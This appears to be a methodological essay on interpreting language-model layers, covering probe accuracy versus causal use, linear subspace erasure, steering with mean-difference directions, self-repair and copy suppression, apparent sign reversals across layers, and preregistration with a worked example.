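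The main experiments use four-layer networks of five types, including transformers and Mamba. The three artificial tasks are to track whether the number of ones so far is odd or even (parity), how deeply brackets are nested, and how a series of swaps and rotations has rearranged three objects. In the first layer of a transformer trained on brackets, the original probe's accuracy before the deletion and the new probe's accuracy were both 1.000. In the last layer of a Mamba network trained on parity, the original probe's accuracy was 0.987 and the new probe's was 0.988. In 58 of 60 trained networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's.

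Jiang explains this with a layer that contains the label y twice, h = (y, y). If a probe reads only the first coordinate, deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe then fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate. The model's accuracy collapses if the later blocks also read the first coordinate, and doesn't change if they read the second. The label is still there in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model needs it.

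The example only works if the two copies differ, for instance in their noise. A penalised probe would weight two identical copies equally, and deleting the direction (1, 1) would remove both. A more general reason for the new probe's success is that a probe direction usually differs from the mean difference. If c is the cosine similarity between them, deleting the probe direction leaves a mean difference √(1 − c²) times as long as the original. For the cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 that Sadeghi and Becker found, 89% to 97% of the length remains.

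### Erasing a subspace

Jiang therefore removes many directions, using the same procedure as amnesic probing, iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a probe and delete its direction from the activations.
2. Train a new probe on what remains and delete its direction too.
3. Repeat until no linear probe beats chance, or until a fixed number of directions is gone.
4. Delete all these directions together while the model runs, and compare the damage with that from the same number of random directions.

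The measure of damage is

relative drop = (normal accuracy − accuracy after deletion) / (normal accuracy − chance)

For parity and the rearrangement task, Jiang reports relative drops of at most 4.9% after deleting a single direction. Erasing the whole subspace cost 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while random subspaces cost at most 3.9%. (An appendix gives drops of 19% and 32% for single directions on parity, without explaining the discrepancy, so the contrast may be smaller than it seems.)

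Jiang repeated the parity test on two pretrained language models after fine-tuning them on the task. The mean relative drop was 0.71 in Pythia-160M and 0.89 in Mamba-130M, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 for random subspaces. The drop varied widely across the four training runs of each model, with standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.19. The erasure was also often incomplete, as only 4 of 16 runs across both models and two tasks reached chance before Jiang had removed the maximum of 256 directions.

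The parity results are less informative than they look because the erased layers were close to the output. Jiang erased directions in one of the last three layers in Pythia and one of the last two in Mamba. After the final layer, only a normalisation and the output step remain, and the output step is usually a linear classifier too. If no linear probe can recover parity there, the output step can hardly recover it either, so a large drop in accuracy is almost guaranteed. The small transformer's result on brackets is better evidence that the model uses the erased information, because the erasure was in the first of four layers. Removing 32 directions there reduced above-chance accuracy by 83%, compared with 4% for 32 random directions.

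One small Mamba was an exception. After Jiang removed 23 directions from its last layer, a new probe for parity performed at chance (0.514), but the network still solved the task. The information presumably survived in a form that linear probes can't detect, and linear erasure can't rule this out at any layer.

Deleting one direction is sometimes enough to erase a yes-or-no property. If the researcher deletes the direction of the mean difference, the class means coincide, so D is zero along every direction. Linear probes then have no difference in means to use, although the classes may still differ in spread. But the deleted direction may also carry other information that the model needs.

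*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) found signs of this in Llama 3.1 8B's answers to medical questions. Liu trained a probe to recognise "overthinking", defined as wrong answers to questions that the model usually gets right. The probe separated these from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class. Erasing the concept lowered the model's accuracy on medical questions by 3.6 percentage points, while ten random erasures changed it by an average of +0.3 points. The model therefore seems to need something in the erased part. However, the overthinking direction overlaps heavily with the general difference between correct and incorrect answers, so the drop doesn't show that the model uses a signal specific to overthinking.

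Liu's study also contains a below-chance result that came from reusing data. Removing three directions from the stored activations cut a probe's accuracy at distinguishing three types of error from 51.4% to 25.8%, below the 33.3% expected by chance. When Liu calculated the directions on one half of the data and tested them on the other, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. The first result probably occurred because removing the differences between class means makes those means equal across the whole data set. A class with a slightly high average in the training part must then have a slightly low one in the test part, so a new probe learns the wrong sign. Researchers should therefore calculate the directions for an ablation from examples they don't use to evaluate it.

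### Where reading is easiest and where deletion does most damage

Jiang also deleted each layer's own probe direction in turn, to see where this did the most damage. This test measures how sensitive the model is to a change in one direction at each layer. It does not establish whether the model needs the property, since the property survives the deletion. The table gives the results for bracket depth, with layers counted from 0 and relative drops in per cent.

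| Model | Layers | Most accurate probe | Drop there | Largest drop at | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | layer 11 | 18.6 | layer 7 | 30.2 ± 19.0 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | layer 22 | 3.8 | layer 9 | 21.2 ± 23.0 |
| Mamba-130M | 24 | layer 23 | 0.7 | layer 19 | 46.3 ± 19.9 |

On the bracket task, the most readable layer lies several blocks above the most sensitive one in every pretrained model. Jiang presents this as a general conclusion, but it does not hold for parity or the rearrangement task. On those tasks, the last layer of Pythia-160M was both the most readable and the most sensitive, and intervening at any layer of Mamba had no clearly larger effect than using random directions.

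Ties between layers also exaggerate the distance between the peaks. Pythia-160M's probe was at or near its maximum from layer 6 onwards. Jiang's own rule for ties picks the shallowest of the nearly equal layers, which put the most readable layer between 6 and 10, depending on the training run. The largest drop was at layer 7, within that range. Mamba's last few layers are better evidence, because the drop shrank there from 46.3% to 0.7% while the probe became more accurate.

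Mamba's output depended almost entirely on the activation at one position in layer 22, even though deleting one direction from it caused only that small drop. When Jiang replaced the entire activation with the one from a different sequence, the output moved 98% of the way to the other sequence's answer.

Random controls are necessary at every layer. For parity, deleting the probe direction did no more damage than deleting a random one at 22 of Mamba's 24 layers and 10 of Pythia-160M's 12. Without the controls, small drops at these layers could look like evidence that the model uses the direction early.

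Hase, Bansal and colleagues had found a similar mismatch in 2023. Causal tracing locates a fact by changing activations and observing the output. According to Jiang's summary, it did not predict which layer was best to edit to change that fact. The layer where one intervention has an effect may therefore not be the layer where a different intervention works best.

### Directions for probing and for steering

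A probe direction can also be a poor choice for steering. Sadeghi and Becker compared probing and steering for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They used the penalised directions described earlier, which approach the mean difference as the penalty λ grows.

A stronger push generally has a larger effect, so the directions were compared at push strengths that gave the same side effect. The side effect was the average change in the model's next-word probabilities on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the most likely false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the log-odds of positive against negative words after "Overall, the experience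 was".

The best probes had a λ about equal to the average within-class variance of a coordinate. The best steering directions had a λ 10 to 316 times as large, which put them closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, setting λ equal to this variance gave a direction close to the best probe, but it had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. Gemma's mean difference was a poor probe, with an AUC of 0.60, but still steered the model's answers.

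Sadeghi and Becker then tested ten depths in each model. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer, directions closer to the mean difference tended to steer better. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference didn't steer at all. The count is weaker evidence than it seems, because neighbouring layers are similar and the sweep compared only six directions per layer. But the result also held at the main layer when they used the same texts for probing and steering. In a second finding, an intermediate direction steered sentiment 27% to 56% better than the mean difference, but with matched texts this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

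The earlier two-coordinate example suggests why a good probe may steer badly. The positive class was higher on both coordinates, but the probe direction was (0.6, −0.3) because the probe used coordinate 2 to cancel noise. Adding this direction lowers coordinate 2, which moves the output away from the positive class if the later blocks depend mainly on that coordinate.

The example can also produce an apparent causal reversal. At the layer with the weaker correlation, the probe direction was (0.9, 0.3), which raises coordinate 2. A researcher who steers with each layer's own probe would see opposite effects at the two layers, even though both layers have the same class difference and the later blocks read the same coordinate. Claiming a causal reversal requires adding the same direction at both layers. Repeating the test with the mean difference is a useful check.

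In Sadeghi and Becker's data, steering also weakened between layers 10 and 28 of Llama, while truthfulness stayed almost as readable. The best truthfulness probe had an AUC of 0.946 at layer 10 and 0.937 at layer 28, but the effect of steering with the mean difference fell from 0.455 to 0.011. The layers are only roughly comparable, because Sadeghi and Becker set the permitted side effect separately at each one. It was about 15 times as large at layer 28 as at layer 4. This doesn't explain the decline, because a larger permitted side effect should have helped steering at layer 28.

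### Negative effects that are too small to interpret

Some of the steering ratios in Sadeghi and Becker's layer sweep look like causal reversals. At each layer, they used half of the held-out questions to choose the direction with the largest effect on truthfulness. They then compared its effect with the mean difference's effect on the other half. These are three of the results for Gemma:

| Layer (of 48) | Mean difference | Chosen direction | Ratio |
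|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.594 | 0.587 | 0.99 |
| 36 | 0.027 | −0.022 | −0.80 |
| 42 | 0.030 | −0.028 | −0.94 |

After the middle layers, the steering effects are close to zero. At layer 42, the chosen direction's effect is less than a twentieth of what it was at layer 21. The ratio is near −1 because the chosen direction's small negative effect is divided by the mean difference's tiny effect. A plot of the ratio alone would make steering look almost equally strong in the opposite direction.

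The confidence intervals for the difference between the two effects lie below zero at both late layers. This supports the claim that the chosen direction was worse than the mean difference on those questions, but it doesn't establish that the chosen direction's own effect was negative. Sadeghi and Becker regard the sign of that effect as unstable because the same direction had looked like the best one on the first half of the questions. The directions at layers 21 and 42 are also different vectors, so even two large effects with opposite signs would not have been a causal reversal in the sense used here.

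The same sweep has a similar case that doesn't involve a ratio. In Llama, the mean difference's effect on truthfulness was −0.016 at layer 4 and +0.309 at layer 8. The layer 4 value is so small that it is better described as no effect than as an opposite effect.

Damage to the model can also look like a reversal. Liu found that steering along the direction common to all types of error lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. Almost any sufficiently strong push can make a model less accurate, so a loss alone doesn't establish that the direction has a reversed effect. Pushing both ways separates the two explanations:

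directional effect = [effect of +a − effect of −a] / 2

Here a is the strength of the push. If accuracy changes by −12 points with +a and by −10 points with −a, the directional effect is −1 point, and most of the loss is general damage. If the changes are −12 and +8 points, the directional effect is −10 points.

Some behaviours also change in the same way under steering in almost any direction. When Sadeghi and Becker steered Llama towards "I don't know", the share of questions it declined to answer rose by 44 percentage points among those to which it had given unstable wrong answers. Steering in a random direction with the same side effect raised that share by 7 points. A reversal of a few points between layers would therefore mean little without a comparison to random directions at both layers.

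### Steering that fades

Steering a model at one layer may not affect its output, even if it changes that layer's probe scores. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B read short stories and rate their happiness, sadness and other qualities after each sentence. Linear probes predicted these ratings well from the activations at layer 9. But steering at a single layer, by adding a probe's direction to the activations, didn't change the ratings. Probes at later layers showed that the effect disappeared within a few layers. Steering at layers 7 to 14 together made the effect last to the output.

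They attribute the fading to self-repair, meaning that later layers correct the disturbance. However, an added vector stays in the residual stream unless a later block writes against it, and later probes could fail to detect it even while it remains there. These probes have their own directions, which may be nearly perpendicular to the added vector. Activations also tend to grow with depth, so a vector of constant size becomes small compared with the differences that later probes measure. Steering at several layers would help with both problems, because the vector added at each layer suits that layer's format and the total change is larger.

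They also found that steering with the mean difference at a single layer did work. This makes general self-repair less likely, because if later layers corrected every disturbance, they should have corrected this one too. The later blocks may respond to the mean difference and be largely unaffected by the probe direction, as Sadeghi and Becker's results would suggest. The study covers one model, so this pattern may not be general.

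A researcher can test for self-repair directly by running the same text with and without steering. If v̂ is the added direction, scaled to length 1, and a is the size of the push, then at any later layer

remaining share = v̂ · (steered activation − normal activation) / a

If the share stays at 1 while the later probes return to normal, nothing has removed the vector. If the share falls to 0, later blocks have cancelled the vector. If it becomes negative, they have overcorrected, which is a true reversal along the added direction.

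### Components that write against earlier ones

Some components counteract signals from earlier layers. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes an attention head in the eleventh of GPT-2 Small's twelve blocks. If earlier blocks predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers that word's score. In "Anna thanked Tom, and Tom thanked", for example, earlier blocks might favour "Tom" because it occurred recently, and the head would make it less likely. This mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's impact.

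The head's contribution has the opposite sign to the earlier blocks' contribution, but it reverses their prediction only if it is larger. *Copy Suppression* reports that the head improves the model's calibration, which is consistent with the head reducing overconfidence.

Copy suppression also affects ablations. Suppose an earlier component adds 3 to the score of "Tom" and the head subtracts 2. Removing that component leaves the head with nothing to suppress, so its −2 disappears too. The score falls by 1 instead of 3, and the removed component seems less important than it was. *Copy Suppression* attributes 39% of the self-repair in one narrow task to this mechanism.

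Other components erase earlier signals. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) studies this in GELU-4L, a four-layer language model in which some attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons remove directions that earlier layers wrote to the residual stream, possibly to free space for other information. The paper introduces a "projection ratio" to measure this erasure.

Erasure can mislead direct logit attribution, a common method that estimates a component's effect on a word's score by multiplying the component's output by the direction that raises that score. If an early head writes +3 along this direction and a later head erases it by writing −3, the method makes both look important, one for the word and one against it, even though their direct contributions cancel. A plot of these contributions by layer would change sign, although the later head only removed the earlier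 signal.

### Tracing a reversal to individual blocks

For a claimed transfer reversal, the earlier sum for D gives each block's contribution along the fixed direction. The contributions between two layers must add up to the change in D, so comparing the two also checks that the researcher extracted the right activations. But the sum doesn't show why a later block wrote in the opposite direction. The block may have responded to the earlier signal, as the copy-suppression head does, or it may have written a separate signal that happens to point the other way.

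The researcher can distinguish these cases by removing the early signal and running the remaining blocks again. In this invented example, D is +2.0 at layer 8, and the researcher wants to know what happens to it by layer 20.

| Cause | Added by blocks 9–20 | D at layer 20 | Added after setting D to 0 at layer 8 | New D at layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overcorrection | −2.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
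| Separate signal | −2.8 | −0.8 | −2.8 | −2.8 |

In the second and third rows, a probe from layer 8 reverses by the same amount in the normal run, so only the intervention distinguishes the two cases. If the reversal is an overcorrection, removing the early signal also removes the negative contribution it caused. If later blocks write a separate signal, removing the early one makes D more negative.

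As in Jiang's two-copy example, setting D to zero along one direction may leave a second copy of the property, and the later blocks may respond to that copy. An overcorrection would then look like a separate signal. To check for this, the researcher should train a new probe at layer 8 after the removal. If that probe still succeeds, the test needs a more complete erasure, with a random subspace of the same size as a control.

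For a causal reversal, the sum has to start from the added vector. Suppose the researcher adds av at layer l, at the token where the model predicts the next word. Let u be the direction in the final activation that favours a formal word over a casual one. Leaving the final normalisation aside, the effect on the model's preference is

effect = a (u · v) + sum over later blocks of u · (change in the block's output)

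The first term is the vector's direct effect through the residual stream. It is the same wherever the researcher adds the vector, so a causal reversal between two layers must come from the way the blocks respond. This is an invented example for a 32-layer model:

| | Added at layer 8 | Added at layer 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Response of blocks 9–24 | −1.3 | – |
| Response of blocks 25–32 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
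| **Total** | **−0.6** | **+0.8** |

Here the reversal comes from blocks 9 to 24. To narrow it down, the researcher can repeat the steering at layer 8 while replacing one block's output with its value from the normal run. If holding block 14 fixed this way makes the total positive, that block's response is necessary for the reversal on these texts. Holding a block fixed also changes what later blocks receive, so the effects of individual blocks may not add up to the total. If no single block makes much difference, the researcher can hold groups of neighbouring blocks fixed.

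## When a layer-wise result supports a hypothesis

Once a result has passed the checks for errors, how much it supports a hypothesis depends on what the hypothesis predicted. A curve over 32 layers can look meaningful in many ways. The early layers may be above chance and the late ones below, or the reverse, or only the middle layers may stand out. If the researcher would have accepted any of these shapes as confirmation, finding one of them is weak evidence.

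### What to fix before looking

The researcher should therefore write down six choices before seeing any test scores. The table gives an invented plan for testing whether a 32-layer model represents an answer's correctness.

| Choice | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Depth range | Average AUC over layers 5–7 (early), 15–17 (middle) and 27–29 (late) |
| Expected sign | Above 0.5 at all three depths |
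| Token | Last token of the answer |
| Data split | Train on trivia questions, test on medical questions; keep both answers to a question together |
| Null | Random directions scored at the same depths |
| Decision rule | A sign counts only if the AUC lies outside the null's 95% range, corrected for three depths |

Fixing the depth need not reduce probing performance much. Sadeghi and Becker chose a layer about 44% of the way up each of their three models in advance, and used their sweep over ten depths only as a check. Averaged over the concepts, the probing AUC at the chosen layer was within 0.004 of the best layer's in every model.

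A researcher who doesn't know which layer to expect an effect in can choose the layer on separate data. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026), a preprint on whether models' explanations reuse the computation behind their answers, divides the examples into one set for developing the method, one for choosing the layer, and one for a single final analysis. The layer also must not be chosen because an intervention worked best there, since reporting that the intervention works at that layer would then be circular.

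The decision rule needs more outcomes than "yes" and "no". *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) followed six Pythia models through training to find out when a property becomes readable and when steering along the probe direction starts to change the output. The protocol allowed an "indeterminate" verdict and ruled out lowering a threshold or switching to another measure later. The verdicts on both main hypotheses were indeterminate. One model size counted as decided only because its confidence interval excluded zero by 5.8 × 10⁻¹², so a report should give the estimates as well as the verdicts.

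*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a model's pretraining, classes a prediction as "unscoreable" when the measurement fails its own validity check. The same category would suit layer curves. If a probe at some layer cannot classify held-out questions from the dataset it was trained on, its sign on a second dataset neither confirms nor refutes the prediction.

### Why the sign has to be predicted

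*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates probing as reproducible but only "maybe" falsifiable. For layer-wise results, much depends on whether the researcher commits to a sign. Suppose a hypothesis predicts an AUC above 0.5 in the late layers, and the possible outcomes have these invented probabilities:

| Outcome | If the hypothesis is true | If it is false | Ratio | Belief afterwards, starting from 50% |
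|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted sign | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 67% |
| Opposite sign | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 20% |
| No clear effect | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 33% |
| An effect of either sign | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 53% |

By Bayes' theorem, the odds on the hypothesis after the result are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A result with the predicted sign doubles the odds. "An effect of either sign", in the last row, barely changes them, because such effects are common even if the hypothesis is false. A researcher who accepts either sign would also make a serious error if the opposite sign appeared, counting it as mild support when it should cut the odds to a quarter of their prior value.

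Researchers can sometimes estimate how likely a result would be if the hypothesis were false. If the alternative is that the probe direction is unrelated to the property, they can use the share of null directions that give a clear effect with the predicted sign. For other alternatives, such as that the probe tracks sentence length, they have to judge which sign the alternative would produce in this data set.

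Predicting signs at two depths is riskier than predicting one, so a correct prediction can give more support. Suppose a hypothesis predicts a positive effect in early layers and a negative one in late layers, and both signs come out right with probability 0.6 if it is true. If it is false, each sign comes out right with probability 0.4. If the depths are also independent, both come out right with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.16 = 3.75. Depths in the same network are rarely independent, so it is better to count how often whole null curves show the predicted pattern.

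### When the sign comes out wrong

Researchers can easily explain an unexpected reversal after seeing it, for example by suggesting that the late layers invert the property in preparation for the output. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) describes the general problem as hypothesising after the results are known. Presenting such an explanation as if it had been the prediction makes readers overconfident, and the finding is less likely to replicate than a confirmatory one. The explanation may still be right, but the researcher chose it because it fits these data, so the fit doesn't test it. To test it, the researcher has to use it to predict the sign in data that played no part in suggesting it.

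*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026), a single-author preprint on Gemma 2 2B, reports a reversed result well. Richards expected a geometric measure of twisting to be larger in planes built from features active in the model at that moment than in planes pairing an active feature with an inactive one. It was smaller, with a difference of −0.29 in the logarithm of the measure (95% interval −0.44 to −0.15). Richards states that the result went in the opposite direction to the prediction, lists several possible causes and leaves the question open.

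The verdict rule in that study is less suitable for reversals because it counts a prediction as "falsified" whenever the whole interval lies below the smallest effect that Richards considered material. The effect could be reversed, absent, or positive but too small to matter. A study of signs should give "reversed" and "negligible" separate verdicts, because they have different implications for the next experiment.

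### Where published standards disagree

Recent proposals mostly agree that a study should report baselines, uncertainty and its exact claim. Barez and colleagues list six standards for probing, which include reporting trends across layers as well as the peak, and stability across random seeds and data splits, but do not include stating the expected sign. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities, comes closer by requiring a report to state which results could have significantly changed its conclusion and whether the evaluators registered this beforehand.

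*Reproducibility* (2025) calls for publishers to require preregistration, a public record of the plan made before the experiment, and notes that AI venues do not currently require it. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, instead prefer minimal guidelines that researchers can keep revising, and warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. The warning is fair, because a plan can fix all six choices and still use a data set in which every correct answer is longer than the wrong one.

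Following one fixed plan is also in tension with trying many. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) used a standard family of methods to find the circuit (the set of connected components) behind one behaviour of GPT-2 Small, and varied seven analysis choices within the range of published practice. Of the 7,561 analyses that produced a result, 48% placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% mainly in late ones. These shares depend on which analyses produced a result, and about half of those used the same evaluation metric. Pairs of analyses that found circuits of equal size still differed 27% of the time on whether the behaviour was mainly in early, middle or late layers.

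The study covers one model and one task, and it concerns circuits, not probes. Still, it shows that a result can depend on the analysis plan even when the plan is fixed in advance. Mahale preregistered the whole grid of analyses, which combines the two approaches. A probing study could do the same with two penalties, two ways of scaling and four training splits, and report how many of the 16 analyses give the predicted sign. The count is not a p-value, because all 16 use much the same data. The grid should contain only analyses that estimate the same quantity. A coefficient and a mean difference can legitimately have opposite signs, so mixing them would exaggerate the disagreement.

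The standards also differ on whether a probing study needs an intervention. Barez and colleagues include causal tests among their six standards. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ask instead that the evidence match the claim. In their example, a successful probe justifies claiming that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. Their rule seems better for layer-wise results, since many of these concern only whether information can be read from a layer or what format it is in.

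### The evidence each claim needs

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable at a depth | The predicted sign on held-out examples and on a second data set, beyond the null range and the surface baseline | A probe with enough training data does no better than the baselines (this counts only against that type of probe) |
| Same format at two depths | Each depth's probe also ranks the classes correctly at the other depth | Each probe works at its own depth but is near or below 0.5 at the other |
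| Reversed format | Probes work at both depths, but a fixed probe and the fixed mean difference both rank the classes wrongly at the second | The mean difference keeps its sign |
| Used by the model | Changing the property shifts the output in the predicted direction, by more than a matched control does | A removal that defeats newly trained probes leaves the behaviour unchanged (this counts only against use in a form those probes can read) |

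Beating chance is often too weak a test of readability. *Before the Choice* (2026), a study of whether models represent future steps before choosing between two actions, compared a probe with a baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's observed choice. On one target, the baseline's paired accuracy was 0.195 and the probe's was 0.020. The probe's result on that target therefore didn't justify looking inside the network, even if it beat chance.

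Researchers can also test format without a probe. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) changes a model's internal states and uses the model itself as the decoder, so any difference in format it finds affects the task. To compare layers this way, a researcher could add layer 10's mean difference to the activations at layer 25, and compare the effect on the output with that of layer 25's own mean difference. Similar effects would suggest that the late blocks can still use the early format.

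Claims that a model uses a direction need a control that closely matches the intervention. Eftekharizadeh gave models a hint naming a wrong answer, then tested whether their explanations depended on the identity of the hint. In the strongest case, a direction for the hint had a larger effect in all three runs than a random direction with matched geometry. But directions produced by the same procedure from scrambled hint labels had 61% to 76% of that effect, so most of it did not depend on which answer the hint named. Eftekharizadeh also recommends measuring how much each intervention changed the activations, because directions of equal length can produce changes of different sizes.

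A failed control justifies only the verdict "not established", because the model may use the property at another layer or in a non-linear form. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports that a direction at layer 18 of Gemma separated two kinds of gambling situation, even in new prompts, but adding that direction did not reliably change how much risk the model took.

Some steering effects come from a general preference for one output. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) recommends testing steered models on related tasks that they could do before steering, and plotting which labels they give before and after. For instance, steering that makes a model favour "yes" raises accuracy on questions whose answer is "yes" and lowers it on the others. If the two kinds of question are in different data sets, this could be mistaken for a reversal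 of direction.

### Replication at matched depths

Repeating an experiment helps only against errors that the repetition could have exposed. Rerunning the probe with new random seeds shows whether its training is stable, but every run still examines the same network. Retraining the network shows whether the depth pattern is typical of that training recipe. Using a new data set can reveal shortcuts, provided it does not contain the same ones. Repeating the experiment on another model family shows whether the pattern extends beyond one architecture and training corpus.

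How the researcher chose the runs also matters. Vo and colleagues picked two of their three owl-trained starting models because much of those models' output passed the data filter. So they say their rates describe only their three chains, not what a randomly chosen starting model would give.

To compare different model families, the researcher has to decide which layers correspond. The simplest rule is to match layers at the same fraction of depth, but this can miss the relevant layers, as the later steering peak in Qwen2.5 showed. Another rule is to match layers by a landmark found on separate data, such as the first layer at which the probe's AUC on held-out training questions gets 90% of the way from chance to its highest value. Either rule is acceptable if the researcher fixes it in advance.

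Choosing a layer after seeing that its result matches the prediction can make a replication worthless. If a false hypothesis has a 40% chance of showing the predicted sign at any one layer, and the researcher can choose among five independent layers, the chance that at least one shows it is 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%, or somewhat less if the layers are correlated.

Agreement between models may also be weaker evidence than it seems. If results from three independent models each double the odds of the hypothesis, together they multiply the odds by eight. But if all three models receive the same questions and those questions contain a shortcut, the shortcut may produce the same result in each, and the second and third models add little evidence. Xun's protocol caps the verdict on a replication at "weak" if the replication covers fewer than three model sizes.

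### A worked case

Suppose the researcher carries out the plan from the start of this section. The test set has 100 medical questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer. Probes trained on trivia have AUCs of 0.71 in the early layers, 0.83 in the middle and 0.31 in the late ones. In the plan, the researcher predicted values above 0.5 throughout.

Each depth has its own probe, so the late result is a contrast reversal. It does not yet show that anything reversed between the middle and the late layers. The researcher goes through the checks from the cheapest to the most expensive:

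1. **Scores on the training task.** These are already on file. If the late probe were near 0.5 on held-out trivia, its medical score would be unscoreable. A score well below 0.5 would suggest swapped labels or a faulty split. The actual values are 0.78, 0.93 and 0.91, so all three probes learned something.
2. **Tokens and layers.** Printing a few tokens and comparing activation norms takes minutes. If the code had read padding in one data set, all three results would have to go. Here the extraction is correct.
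3. **Null directions.** If 0.31 were inside the null range, there would be no reversal to explain. The corrected ranges are 0.27 to 0.73 for the early layers, 0.34 to 0.66 for the middle and 0.35 to 0.65 for the late ones. The early result is therefore undecided, while the middle and late ones count.
4. **Surface features.** If no simple feature changed sides between the data sets, the researcher would have to look for a subtler difference. But answer length does. Correct answers tend to be longer in the trivia set (AUC 0.68 for length alone) and shorter in the medical set (0.27). For the 40 medical questions whose two answers are about equally long, the late probe's AUC is 0.62. That is too few questions to establish a positive sign, but the reversal is gone.
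5. **A new probe for the medical questions.** Flipping the late probe would already give an AUC of 0.69, so a new probe that did worse would point to an error or too few examples. On held-out questions it reaches 0.87, above the 0.73 that a preference for shorter answers would give. The late layers therefore contain more than length.
6. **The middle probe in the late layers.** If it ranked the answers wrongly in both data sets, that would be evidence of a transfer reversal, and the mean difference would be the next thing to test. Values near 0.5 would suggest that the direction had rotated or that the signal was elsewhere. It has an AUC of 0.88 on trivia and 0.74 on medicine, so the old direction still works.
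7. **New questions.** The researcher found the length explanation after seeing the reversal, so it needs a test of its own. It predicts a late AUC above 0.5 on new medical questions with answers of equal length. If the AUC were again clearly below 0.5, length would not be the cause.
8. **Interventions.** These are necessary only for a claim about use. Opposite effects of the same direction in the middle and late layers, both larger than those of the controls, would be a causal reversal. No effect would leave use unestablished.

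After six checks, the prediction has failed in the late layers and is undecided in the early ones. The middle-layer result supports the hypothesis that correctness is readable there, because a probe that relied on length would have scored below 0.5 on the medical questions, and this one scored 0.83. The late reversal most likely comes from answer length, though this remains a hypothesis until step 7. There is no evidence that the network inverts its representation of correctness, and the study has not tested whether the network uses that representation.

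If the plan had predicted a late reversal, step 3 would have counted as a success, and the researcher might have stopped there. But the surface check would have been just as necessary, because the difference in length predicts the same sign. Predicting the sign correctly helps rule out an alternative explanation only if that alternative predicts a different result.

### Room for exploration

One objection is that such rules would stifle a young field. Researchers often sweep all the layers because they don't know what to expect, and many interesting effects were surprises. The main proposals allow for this. Lan and colleagues think it was good for the field to start out free-form, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts hypothesis-generating work from its framework. Barez and colleagues think probing is most productive for generating hypotheses.

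The rules let researchers search freely but limit what they may conclude from the search. An exploratory report can present an unexpected reversal at layer 22 as something to test. It should show all the layers and say how many data sets, tokens and probe types the researcher tried. A confirmatory report tests a prediction about the direction of an effect on data that the researcher did not use in the search. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template for labeling each analysis as exploratory or confirmatory and disclosing pilot tests.

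*Before the Choice* reports that its main hypothesis was "not met". A follow-up showed that the original design had made the probe insensitive to the identities of the labels, so the failure did not prove that the representation was absent. A redesigned test again found no additional signal for the option the model had not chosen. The paper labels that finding exploratory and keeps its original verdict.

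The extra work is often modest. *Reproducibility* notes that preregistration can cause stress and lengthen projects, but researchers who have used it generally recommend it. Most checks on probes can reuse the stored activations, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that several kinds of null need at most one more pass through the model. The simplest precaution is to set aside half of the questions before the first layer sweep.

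A preregistered plan is weaker evidence in this field than in medicine, where the patients' results do not exist when the trial begins. Anyone can run a public model on a public data set, look at the layer curve, and then register what they saw as a prediction. Disclosing pilot tests helps only if the researcher is honest. Test questions written after the registration date, ideally by someone else, are a better safeguard.
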